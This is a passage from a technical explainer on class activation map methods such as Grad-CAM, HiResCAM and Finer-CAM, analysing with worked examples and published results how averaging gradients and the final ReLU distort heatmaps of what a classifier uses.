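where $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is the weight for one cell of one feature map and $b^c$ is the bias. The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is simply $w^{c,k}_{ij}$. Substituting it into the formula for HiResCAM gives

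$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}, \qquad y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j} H^c_{ij}.$$

Each cell of the map is therefore the exact amount that this position added to the score or subtracted from it. Setting every feature map to zero at that position would change the score by the same amount. Grad-CAM uses the average weight $\alpha^c_k$ instead, which produces an error of

$$M^c_{ij} - H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \big(\alpha^c_k - w^{c,k}_{ij}\big)\, A^k_{ij}.$$

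The error disappears when each feature map's weight is the same at every position. It can also cancel across feature maps, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this.

### Where the guarantee stops

Draelos and Carin limit their guarantee to the last convolutional layer of a network where that layer is followed by one fully connected layer, with or without global average pooling in between. They knew of no gradient-based method that could guarantee, for every architecture and layer, class-specific maps that highlight only the locations the network used.

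A small example shows why the proof fails with a second layer. Suppose a hidden unit between the feature map and the score computes $\max(0, a_2 - a_3)$, where $a_2 = 3$ and $a_3 = 4$ are the values at steps 2 and 3. The unit outputs zero and both gradients are zero, so both products are zero and HiResCAM highlights neither step. Yet setting $a_3$ to zero would raise the unit's output to 3, so step 3 was suppressing the evidence from step 2.

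The products can also be too large. If the unit computes $\max(0, a_2 + a_3 - 4)$ and both values are 3, it outputs 2. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns 3 to each step, for a total of 6. Removing either step would lower the output by only 2. A gradient may not predict the effect of removing a feature when there is a nonlinear layer between the feature and the output.

Even where the guarantee holds, each cell shows only a net amount. If one feature adds 5 at a position and another subtracts 5, the cell is zero. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes a variant called GradCAM Elementwise, which removes negative products before adding across feature maps. This variant would show 5 in that cell, revealing the support but not the inhibition, and the map would no longer add up to the class score.

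Researchers also use position-wise products where the proof does not apply. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife detection in aerial photographs, used HiResCAM and LayerCAM because its maps needed to pick out small, low-contrast or partly hidden animals. LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, keeps a separate gradient for each position. One of the study's networks was Faster R-CNN, an object detector with several further layers between the chosen convolutional block and the class score. Avoiding the average is still sensible there, but the values are no longer an exact breakdown of the score.

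### HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs with 20 annotated classes. They trained on 7,087 images and tested on 1,449. Because the two methods would have given identical maps on standard ResNets and DenseNets, Draelos and Carin changed the end of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. They added a convolutional layer with 512 feature maps to each network, followed by one fully connected layer, with no global average pooling.

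Their faithfulness measure was the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each map and the locations the network had used. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes in the ResNet, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes in the DenseNet. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class in both networks.

HiResCAM's zero follows from the proof that its map is identical to the reference, so it is not an experimental finding. The Grad-CAM figures do show that the averaging error is present in trained networks, but their size is harder to judge because Draelos and Carin give no comparison value, such as the distance between two unrelated maps.

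Grad-CAM did slightly better than HiResCAM in a localisation test. Draelos and Carin scored the methods by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the annotated object divided by the total area they cover. They chose the best cut-off separately for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM in the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet. Some classes in the DenseNet showed much larger differences, with HiResCAM leading by 6.0 points for birds and Grad-CAM by 5.7 points for sofas.

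Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of ResNet maps, each with one map from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, without being told the methods' names. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, which gave 3,750 judgements from 42 people. They more often chose the Grad-CAM map as smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, as better focused on the named object in 18, and as bigger in 16. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

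A viewer choosing between the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps by eye would therefore often prefer the less faithful one. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging expands the map beyond the locations the network used, sometimes onto more of the object. For example, if a classifier needs only a dog's face, a map that covers the whole dog scores better on localisation but misrepresents the evidence. Averaging doesn't always expand the map, though. For potted plants, workers called the HiResCAM map bigger in 68% of answers and the Grad-CAM map bigger in 22%.

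In chest scans, the same error could mislead a doctor about which organ mattered to the prediction. In Draelos and Carin's maps for two lung abnormalities from the AxialNet network, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and heart. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the methods disagree about the organ.

### Time series with different weights for different segments

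Position can matter more in a signal than in a photograph. A cat is usually still a cat on the other side of the picture, but the same rise in a sensor reading may mean something different at the start of a movement than at its end. Lee, Lee and Yu (2021) argue in *Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification* that global pooling discards this timing information.

Their alternative divides each series into a few segments and pools each segment separately. The network learns a typical pattern for each segment and finds the boundaries in a new recording with dynamic time warping, which aligns series by stretching or compressing time. It then applies different class weights to different segments. On 85 single-channel and 30 multichannel datasets, this pooling had the best average rank of the three kinds they compared.

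A single channel weight cannot describe such a network. In the four-step example, suppose the network sums the values within each of two segments, then multiplies the sum for steps 1 and 2 by +3 and the sum for steps 3 and 4 by −1. The gradients are [+3, +3, −1, −1], and their average is again 1. Grad-CAM therefore shows [0, 3, 3, 0], while the actual contributions are [0, 9, −3, 0].

Lee and colleagues therefore multiply each feature at each time point by its gradient at that point, then add the products across features. This is the HiResCAM formula with one position index instead of two. With sum pooling, each value in the map is exactly the sum of the features at that time point, weighted by the segment's class weights. With max pooling, only the largest value of each feature in a segment receives a gradient, so the map can be sparse.

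The example maps are for GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, and TwoLeadECG, a dataset of heartbeats. The new network's maps marked regions that differed more clearly between the classes than the maps from a globally pooled network of almost the same accuracy did. The comparison changes both the network and the calculation of the map, so it does not show how much position-wise weighting contributed. Computing an ordinary Grad-CAM map on the new network would have separated the two effects.

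### Highlights where the network is blind

A direct way to expose the averaging error is to build a network that cannot use part of its input and check whether the heatmap highlights that part. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau did this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), first in theory and then with a trained image classifier.

Their theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. It assumes that the linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of every pooled feature map, so roughly the lower half of the image cannot affect the output. The layer's other weights and all filter values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The pooled feature maps must have an even number of rows, and the network must have more than 20 filters.

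Under these assumptions, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image patch under the filter is not completely black, including in the blind half. The lower bound on this expected value grows with the brightness of the patch and, when there are many filters, roughly with the square root of the number of filters. It does not depend on whether the network can use the patch.

The proof works because the channel weight, though made smaller by zeroing the lower weights, still multiplies the lower half of the feature map. For any given set of filters, the signed map at each active cell is equally likely to be positive or negative. The ReLU removes the negative outcomes, so the average over random networks is positive. The theorem therefore proves that nothing in Grad-CAM's calculation excludes the blind positions, though it does not predict a highlight at every one of them in a particular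 network.

The theorem also applies only before training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research in which networks stay close to their random starting weights under certain conditions, but they treat the restriction as a limitation. To test a trained network, they removed the last max-pooling layer from VGG-16, which left a 14 × 14 grid before the first dense layer. They fixed that layer's weights at zero for the lower nine rows of the grid, so the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect any class score.

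With the mask, the network's first guess was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% without it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop was small because most objects in ImageNet photographs are near the center.

The researchers made two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. STACK-MIX joins the upper 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the lower 54 rows of another from the same class. STACK-GEN contains more natural-looking scenes, generated with DALL·E 3, of one animal stacked on another of the same kind. The researchers cropped these scenes so that one animal lay mostly in the blind zone. Both sets are demanding because the blind zone contains features that would support the predicted class if the network could use them.

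The score for each enlarged heatmap is the L2 norm inside the blind zone as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. A map that is zero throughout the zone scores 0, and a uniform map would score about 49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
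| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM's maps were much weaker in the blind zone than elsewhere, but far from empty. Since the norm squares each value, a score of 22.7 means that the zone holds about 5% of the map's summed squares. ScoreCAM and AblationCAM don't use gradients, but they made the same error because they too apply one weight to each whole feature map. ScoreCAM calculates that weight by running the network on masked images, and AblationCAM does so by removing the feature map. EigenCAM, which ignores the chosen class, did about as badly as a uniform map.

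HiResCAM's score of zero follows from the design of the network. Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not cover the modified VGG-16, because it has three dense layers, but a cell whose outgoing weights are all zero has a zero gradient whatever the later layers do. The test shows that position-wise weighting excludes disconnected cells, but not whether the values at the connected cells are accurate.

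Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that HiResCAM's enlarged maps were blank over the lowest 136 pixel rows, or 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% could not influence the network's score. Receptive fields and upsampling account for the difference. The mask disconnects the lower nine rows of the grid and leaves the upper five. The fifth row is centred near pixel row 72, but its receptive field spans 196 pixels and reaches down to row 170. Pixels above row 170 can therefore influence the score through one of the five connected rows.

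HiResCAM assigns a contribution to the cell where it enters the dense layer, not to the pixels that caused it. Bilinear interpolation then fades the map to zero between the centre of the fifth row of cells and the centre of the sixth, which is near pixel row 88. The heatmap is blank from pixel row 89 down, so it leaves out 82 rows that the network could use.

The same geometry makes Grad-CAM's result in this test look better than it should. Cells in rows 6 to 10 of the grid are also disconnected, so any contribution Grad-CAM assigns to them is equally unfounded. The measure ignores most of these values because they lie over pixels that can still affect the class score through other cells.

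## What the final ReLU removes

Averaging the gradients can hide inhibition before Grad-CAM computes the signed map. The final ReLU then sets the map's negative values to zero, which removes any inhibition they still show. This loss occurs even in networks with global average pooling, where averaging hides nothing.

### Two kinds of missing evidence

In the earlier four-step example, a sharp peak supports the class and a slow drift counts against it. The signed map is [0, 6, −1, −4], and the ReLU turns it into [0, 6, 0, 0].

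At step 3, the peak adds 2 to the class score and the drift subtracts 3. The feature maps sum to −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the heatmap shows neither the inhibition nor the weaker support. At step 4, the drift subtracts 4 and nothing supports the class, so the ReLU removes only inhibition. In the heatmap, both steps look like step 1, where the network found neither feature.

Without the final ReLU, the map would show the −4 at step 4. At step 3 it would show only the net −1, so showing the 2 of support and the 3 of inhibition would require a separate map for each.

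The heatmap looks like strong evidence for the class, although the class score is only 1. If the drift at step 4 were 9 instead of 4, the score would be −4 and the heatmap would stay the same. Dividing each map by its own maximum also hides differences in magnitude, since [0, 6, 0, 0] and [0, 0.06, 0, 0] both become [0, 1, 0, 0].

In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 assigned the class "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell below 10⁻¹⁶, yet the Grad-CAM map for that class still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is fair if the aim is to find the cat. But the map does not show that the network had all but ruled out "tiger cat". It also does not show whether evidence against that class had appeared or only the airliner score had risen.

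A map's strength before rescaling does carry some of this information. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for a network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. A map counted as correct if its peak fell on an annotated object of the class, or if the threshold rejected a class that was absent from the image. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58% of cases, against 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier method. After rescaling, every nonblank map has a maximum of 1, so this threshold would no longer work.

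### The localisation test behind the ReLU

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only positive influence, and they expected negative cells to belong mostly to other categories in the image. To check the choice, they measured top-1 localisation error on the ILSVRC validation set with and without the ReLU. The error was 59.65% with it and 74.98% without it. (The figure of 56.51% given earlier for Grad-CAM comes from a more elaborate evaluation with ten crops of each image.)

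A rise of 15 percentage points is good evidence that the ReLU helps locate objects. A box should enclose the object, and evidence against the class often lies outside it, so deleting that evidence can improve the box regardless of how it affected the network's output. The test does not measure whether a map marks inhibition correctly, so it does not show that negative values are meaningless.

In the same comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues also replaced every gradient with its absolute value, which treats evidence against the class as evidence for it. In the four-step example, this would produce the map [0, 6, 5, 4] and highlight the drift as support. The localisation error nevertheless fell to 58.19%, slightly better than standard Grad-CAM. They noted that the maps looked a bit worse and that localisation error does not fully capture how well a map separates classes, since most ImageNet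 images contain only one class.

That remark also casts some doubt on their explanation that the 15-point rise occurs because negative values indicate confusion between several classes in the image. The way the boxes are drawn may explain much of the rise. If the 15% cut-off applied directly to the signed map, negative cells would fall below it anyway, so removing the ReLU would change little.

The result would be different if the software first rescaled the signed map to a range from 0 to 1. The map [0, 6, −1, −4] would become [0.4, 1, 0.3, 0], with zero moved to 0.4, well above the 15% cut-off. The box would then cover steps 1 to 3 instead of step 2 alone. Zero ends up above the cut-off whenever the magnitude of the most negative value is more than about 18% of the most positive value. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and repeating the test with the cut-off applied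 before rescaling would check it.

Selvaraju and colleagues produced evidence of negative influence in their occlusion maps for "tiger cat". Masking some regions lowered the class score, while masking others raised it. They suggest that the regions that raised the score when masked may contain other, confusing classes. A Grad-CAM map can correspond only to the regions whose removal lowers the score.

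Users sometimes mistake inhibition for irrelevance. *Demystifying Deep Learning-based Brain Tumor Segmentation with 3D UNets and Explainable AI* (2025), a study of networks that outline tumours in brain scans, interprets negative gradients as a sign that a feature is unimportant to the model. A gradient near zero would indicate that, but a negative gradient means that increasing the feature lowers the score. In the four-step example, one more unit of drift lowers the score by as much as one more unit of peak raises it.

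### Negative gradients in Grad-CAM++

Some variants of Grad-CAM discard inhibition before the final ReLU. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, set every negative gradient to zero before combining the gradients into a channel weight:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} q^{ck}_{ij}\,\max\Big(0,\, \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big), \qquad Y^c = e^{y^c}.$$

The coefficient $q^{ck}_{ij}$ gives each position its own importance. Starting from the exponential of the class score makes the coefficients easier to calculate without changing the signs of the gradients. If the feature maps contain no negative values, the final ReLU then removes nothing. In the four-step example, the drift gets a weight of zero, and the map is proportional to [0, 6, 2, 0]. Step 3 appears as support, although its net effect on the score is negative.

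Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this choice on 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 with VGG-16. They multiplied each image by its enlarged heatmap, which darkens the areas outside the highlights, and ran the network on the result. The average drop is the mean percentage loss of confidence in the class, so lower values are better. The win rate is the share of images on which the network loses less confidence with a method's heatmap than with Grad-CAM's.

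| Method | Average drop | Images with increased confidence | Win rate against Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 28.54% | 21.43% | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.53% | 18.96% | 61.47% |
| Grad-CAM++ with negative gradients kept | 32.43% | 19.12% | 26.09% |

Keeping the negative gradients raised the average drop from 19.53% to 32.43%, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that positive gradients are critical for weighting feature maps. But ordinary Grad-CAM also averages in negative gradients and did better than their modified version, so the presence of negative gradients cannot fully explain the result.

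The formula for the coefficients suggests another cause. Write $g$ for the gradient of the class score at a cell and $S$ for the sum of the feature map. In a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, the coefficient for a nonzero gradient simplifies to

$$q = \frac{1}{2 + gS}.$$

For the drift, $g = -1$ and $S = 7$, so the coefficient is −1/5, and multiplying it by the negative gradient gives a positive weight. The modified method would therefore count the drift as support and give it twice the weight of the peak. The published formula produces the same reversal at any cell with a negative gradient where $gS$ is below −2, although the reported figures do not show how often this happened in VGG-16. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether inhibition carries information.

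It also does not test the final ReLU, which all three methods apply. The measure shows only whether the highlighted areas are enough to preserve the network's confidence. A perturbation test for inhibition would remove the negative cells and check whether the class score rises. In the four-step example, removing step 4 would raise the score from 1 to 5.

### Whether to apply the ReLU before or after adding

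A map that shows only supporting evidence can remove negative values either before or after the weighted feature maps are added together. Grad-CAM adds the maps first, then applies the ReLU. Cai argues in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that this is the right order.

The argument uses the Shapley value, which divides the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Players join one at a time, and each player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over all possible orders. Cai treats each grid position, with the values of all feature maps there, as one player and the network's output as the payoff.

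Calculating exact Shapley values would require the output for every subset of positions. Cai avoids this by approximating the output with a straight line through its current value, using the gradients as slopes. Under this approximation, a position adds the same amount regardless of which positions are already included. That amount is the sum over feature maps of gradient times value, which is the HiResCAM formula.

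A positive Shapley value means that the position as a whole raised the output, so the terms at a position must be added before deciding what to hide. At step 3 of the example, the Shapley value is 2 − 3 = −1, so the position should not appear as support. If the −3 were removed before adding, the position would be displayed with a value of 2.

Cai illustrates the problem with a picture of a cat and a dog and a map for the class "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that the network ranked as least likely. A good map for the orchid should not focus on either animal. According to Cai, LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++ and GradCAM Elementwise are prone to highlighting the animals anyway, and all three apply a ReLU before adding up the features' contributions. In these methods, a feature with a slight positive weight for the orchid can highlight an animal even if other features at the same place count more strongly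 against the orchid.

The measured differences between the methods are small. On the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, Cai found an average drop of 13.84% for Grad-CAM with a ResNet-50, against 14.26% for GradCAM Elementwise and 14.27% for Grad-CAM++. With a ResNet-18, the figures were 18.73%, 19.84% and 19.86%. These maps explain the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for VGG-16 above. They still show that removing negative gradients early does not always improve this measure.

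The Shapley argument determines the order of the two operations but does not justify hiding the negative values, because Shapley values add up to the full payoff only if the negative ones are included. In the same paper, Cai notes that some areas may count against a prediction and suggests using the map before the ReLU as the explanation.

### Recovering the discarded half

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a way to display negative evidence. They reverse the sign of every gradient, then follow the usual steps. They call the result a counterfactual explanation because removing the highlighted content should make the network more confident in the class.

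Reversing the gradients reverses the channel weights and therefore the whole signed map. The counterfactual map is

$$N^c_{ij} = \max\big(0,\, -M^c_{ij}\big), \qquad M^c_{ij} = L^c_{ij} - N^c_{ij}.$$

The counterfactual map contains the negative values that Grad-CAM discards from the signed map, with their signs flipped. In the four-step example, the counterfactual map is [0, 0, 1, 4]. Subtracting it from the Grad-CAM map [0, 6, 0, 0] gives back the signed map [0, 6, −1, −4]. The counterfactual map needs no second backward pass, because both maps use the same gradients.

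Its prediction about the effect of removing content is exact in this example. In a network with further nonlinear layers, it is only an estimate, for the same reason that HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to such networks. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the idea with maps for "cat" and "dog".

Rescaling the Grad-CAM and counterfactual maps separately would make comparing them misleading. The Grad-CAM map would become [0, 1, 0, 0] and the counterfactual map [0, 0, 0.25, 1], so the inhibition of 4 would look as bright as the support of 6. Dividing both maps by 6 preserves the ratio. The combined map can then use one colour for support, another for inhibition and a neutral colour for zero. Keeping zero fixed also avoids the shift that can enlarge the boxes in a localisation test.

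Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, returns the signed map by default and applies the final ReLU only if the user asks for it. If a library always applies the ReLU, a user can recover the signed map by explaining the negated class score and subtracting the result from the ordinary map, but only if the library returns both maps before rescaling.

A signed map still shows only the net value at step 3. *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) describes a method that splits the weights by sign before adding the feature maps. The user sets how much of the negative part to keep, from 0 to 1. In the four-step example, keeping none of it gives [0, 6, 2, 0], keeping half gives [0, 6, 0.5, −2], and keeping all of it gives the signed map. The setting therefore determines whether step 3 appears as support or inhibition. Showing the positive part, [0, 6, 2, 0], beside the size of the negative part,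 [0, 0, 3, 4], would avoid that choice.

### Blank maps

If no cell of the signed map is positive, the ReLU produces a blank map. This happened for a few samples in *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues, 2021), which applied Grad-CAM to a network that recognised Latin letters and characters of Devanagari, a script used for many Indian languages.

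Ralekar and colleagues used a network with six convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer, so averaging the gradients could give a feature a negative channel weight even at positions where it supported the class. They replaced the averages with position-wise products of gradients and activations, the same calculation as in HiResCAM.

They also gave a statistical reason. After training, the weights of the last layer had a mean of about −0.0017 and roughly followed a normal distribution. Suppose that the weights are independent and that a position-wise cell has mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. On a grid of $n \times n$ cells, the probabilities of a positive value are

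$$P(H > 0) = \Phi\Big(\frac{\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\Big), \qquad P(M > 0) = \Phi\Big(\frac{n\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\Big),$$

where $H$ is the position-wise value, $M$ is the Grad-CAM value and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if $\mu_1/\sigma_1$ is −0.1 and the grid has 14 × 14 cells, the probability falls from 46% to 8%. Averaging removes much of the variation between weights but keeps their negative mean.

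But trained weights aren't independent of the features in an image, and the network tends to predict a class whose weights match those features. Ralekar and colleagues' argument explains why averaging can produce more blank maps, but it cannot predict how often they occur.

A blank map can also be correct. Suppose a network with global average pooling and no biases gives three classes the scores −2, −5 and −7. The softmax assigns the first class 95% probability, because it depends only on the differences between scores. The signed map for that class has a negative sum and may have no positive cells, in which case the ReLU leaves it blank. Position-wise products would not help, because they give the same map in this network.

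A nearly blank map may be more misleading than a blank one, because rescaling raises its largest value to 1, however small that value was. The signed map [−3, 0.01, −2, −4] becomes [0, 0.01, 0, 0] after the ReLU and [0, 1, 0, 0] after rescaling. Reporting the signed map's minimum and maximum beside the heatmap would reveal such cases.

### Feature maps with negative values

Selvaraju and colleagues specify feature maps that have already passed through a ReLU. If a user selects the layer before that ReLU, a negative weight can multiply a negative value, giving a positive product that looks like support for the class.

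Suppose the drift feature has the values [−3, 0, 3, 4] before its ReLU. The ReLU changes the −3 at step 1 to zero, so that value cannot affect the class score and its gradient is zero. The gradients are [0, 0, −1, −1], and their average is −0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies every value by this average and gets [1.5, 0, −1.5, −2], so step 1 appears to support the class because of a value that the ReLU removed.

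Some newer networks replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU, which let small negative values through to the next layer. In these networks, a positive product of weight and activation may mean that the network uses the opposite of a feature as evidence. A reader cannot distinguish this from an ordinary feature with a positive weight by looking at the map alone.

### Shifting every class score together

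Even with rectified feature maps, a sign in a class map is harder to interpret than it looks. Adding the same function of the feature maps to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, whatever the function, but it also adds that function's signed map to the map of every class.

Oh and Noh (2025) derive this in *Beyond Softmax* for networks with global average pooling. Adding a constant $\delta$ to feature map $k$'s weight for every class changes each class activation map from $M^c_{ij}$ to $M^c_{ij} + \delta A^k_{ij}$. The probabilities do not change, but the heatmap becomes brighter or darker wherever the feature is strong. A large enough negative $\delta$ can make a region that appeared to support the class appear to inhibit it.

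We call the class in the four-step example class A and add a class B, for which the peak has weight 0 and the drift has weight −2.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0 | 6 | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| Class B | 0 | 0 | −6 | −8 | −14 |
| A minus B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

The drift lowers class A's score, but it lowers class B's score twice as much, so it makes class A more probable. Removing step 4 would raise A's score from 1 to 5 and B's from −14 to −6, shrinking the gap between them from 15 to 11. The signed map for class A correctly marks the drift as inhibiting A's score, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the drift made class A less probable.

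Adding 2 to the drift's weight for both classes changes the map for class A to [0, 6, 5, 4] and the map for class B to zero everywhere. The network still gives every input the same probabilities, but the inhibition in the map for class A has turned into support.

Training partly restricts this freedom. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the updates to a feature's last-layer weights sum to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of those weights where it started, usually near zero, and weight decay pulls it closer to zero. If the average is exactly zero, the signed map for a class equals its average difference from the maps of all classes. A negative cell then means that the position supports this class less than it supports the average class.

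Oh and Noh instead propose copying the network's classification layers, giving the copy new weights, and training it to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. A sigmoid function turns each of the copy's scores into its own probability, so adding a constant to every score would now change the outputs. The original layers still determine the class, and the map is computed from the copy.

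The results are mixed. On ImageNet, the share of images with both the right class and an accurate box rose from 37.04% to 44.68% for Grad-CAM with VGG-16, but fell from 41.14% to 40.34% with a ResNet-50 and from 34.57% to 33.72% with InceptionV3. On photographs of car models, Grad-CAM's average drop improved from 29.53% to 3.66% with a ResNet-50, while plain CAM's worsened from 31.45% to 43.58% with VGG-16.

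The new map also explains layers that did not make the original decision. Those layers may use the same features differently, so a better score on these tests doesn't show that the map is more faithful to the original classifier. The training gives negative weights a clear meaning, but Oh and Noh set them to zero before adding the feature maps, so their final heatmap still shows no inhibition.

### Maps of the difference between two classes

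Subtracting one class score from another removes anything the two scores share, so the row for A minus B in the table above is the same before and after the shift. A map of this difference shows why the network preferred one class to the other, which is often what a user wants to know.

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) develops such maps for classes that look alike. Its example is the blue grosbeak, which resembles the grandala. Both birds have blue bodies and differ mainly in wing colour. Ordinary Grad-CAM produces almost the same map for both classes because the blue body raises both scores. The final ReLU does not remove the body, since the body counts as support for each bird.

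Finer-CAM computes gradients of $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Because differentiation is linear, the channel weights become

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k.$$

By default, Finer-CAM averages the comparisons with the three most similar classes and then applies the ReLU. Applying the ReLU before comparing classes can hide differences between them. In the four-step example, the heatmaps for classes A and B after the ReLU are [0, 6, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 0, 0]. Subtracting B's heatmap from A's gives [0, 6, 0, 0], which misses the support for A relative to B at steps 3 and 4. Subtracting the signed maps instead gives [0, 6, 5, 4].

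Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 by default. A shared function cancels completely only when $\gamma$ is 1, so 40% of it remains at the default. For classes A and B, the map would be [0, 6, 2.6, 0.8] before the shift and [0, 6, 5, 4] after it. The default keeps more of the object visible than $\gamma = 1$ does, but the map's values then depend partly on the shared function, which the probabilities do not determine.

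The tests of Finer-CAM used a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The main measure masks the 5% of pixels with the highest values, then subtracts the drop in confidence for the similar class from the drop for the target class. Finer-CAM raised this difference from Grad-CAM's 0.174 to 0.192 on a dataset of 525 bird species, from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on a dataset of car models.

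These gains are consistent but modest, and the measure favours a method designed to separate similar classes. In a more conventional test, which gradually deletes highlighted pixels and tracks only the target class, the score improved from 0.079 to 0.076 on the larger bird dataset and stayed at 0.024 on the other two. Zhang and colleagues therefore have better evidence that Finer-CAM finds distinguishing details than that it explains a single class score more faithfully.

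Finer-CAM's ReLU removes regions that favour the similar class over the target. Swapping the two classes recovers them. With one comparison class and $\gamma = 1$, the signed map for B minus A is the negative of the map for A minus B, so the two heatmaps together contain all the information in the signed difference.

Explaining the softmax probability instead of the class score also produces a comparison. Cai shows that the signed map for the probability $p^c$ is

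$$M^{c,\text{prob}}_{ij} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \big(M^c_{ij} - M^k_{ij}\big),$$

where $k$ now runs over the other classes. The map compares the chosen class with every alternative and gives the most probable alternatives the most weight. In one example with a ResNet-18, the ordinary map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a dog in the picture, and the map for the probability did not.

This version fails when the network is nearly certain, because the probabilities of all the other classes approach zero and so does the map. In Cai's example, the network recognised an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, but the map for the probability did not highlight the animal. Cai instead explains the class score plus the logarithm of the probability, which adds the ordinary class map back in. This keeps the map from vanishing but also restores its dependence on shifts shared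 by all the classes. Explaining the difference between two class scores avoids both problems, though the user has to choose the second class.

### Features that are absent

Changing the sign or the comparison class cannot make an absent feature visible. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature's value by its weight, so a feature whose value is zero contributes nothing, however large its weight.

Atrial fibrillation illustrates the difficulty, because one of its signs is the absence of a P wave. Suppose a network detects P waves with a single filter that has a weight of −1 for atrial fibrillation. In a normal recording with ten P waves, each with a value of 1, the filter lowers the atrial fibrillation score by 10 before any pooling, and the signed map marks the P waves as inhibition. In a recording of atrial fibrillation, the filter finds no P waves, so its feature map is zero everywhere.

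The second recording scores 10 points higher because the P waves are missing, but its map shows nothing where they should be. Subtracting the map for another class does not help, because the filter contributes zero to that map too. Seeing the effect requires either a comparison with a recording that contains P waves or another filter in the network that responds to the flat stretch before each heartbeat.

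## Using earlier layers and combining several

Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, so they could recover some of the spatial detail that the last layer loses. The forward pass already computes their feature maps, and the backward pass only has to continue a little further to reach them. However, Grad-CAM's formula is poorly suited to early layers.

### Why plain Grad-CAM gets worse at early layers

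Selvaraju and colleagues saw Grad-CAM maps of photographs get worse at earlier layers. *DeepMerge* (2020) found the same pattern in an example galaxy image. It applied Grad-CAM to a small network that recognises merging galaxies and has three convolutional layers, with 8, 16 and 32 filters. The maps improved from the first layer to the third.

Features in early layers are less specific to a class, so a positive channel weight can highlight every steep slope in a heart recording, including slopes unrelated to the diagnosis.

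The gradients at earlier layers also vary more between positions, so averaging them loses more information. Suppose an early feature map has the values 2, 3, 5 and 2. The next layer has one filter, which subtracts each value from the one after it, so its output after the ReLU is 1, 2 and 0. The class score is the sum of these outputs, 3.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
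| Early feature map | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, with channel weight 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × feature map | −2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Positive gradient × feature map | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At the later layer, every gradient is 1, and Grad-CAM returns the exact contributions, [1, 2, 0]. At the early layer, it returns a blank map. This would happen with any input, because each active output of the filter adds one gradient of −1 and one of +1, which cancel in the average. Filters that detect edges or slopes often have weights that nearly add up to zero, so Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map can be close to zero even when the score depends on those filters.

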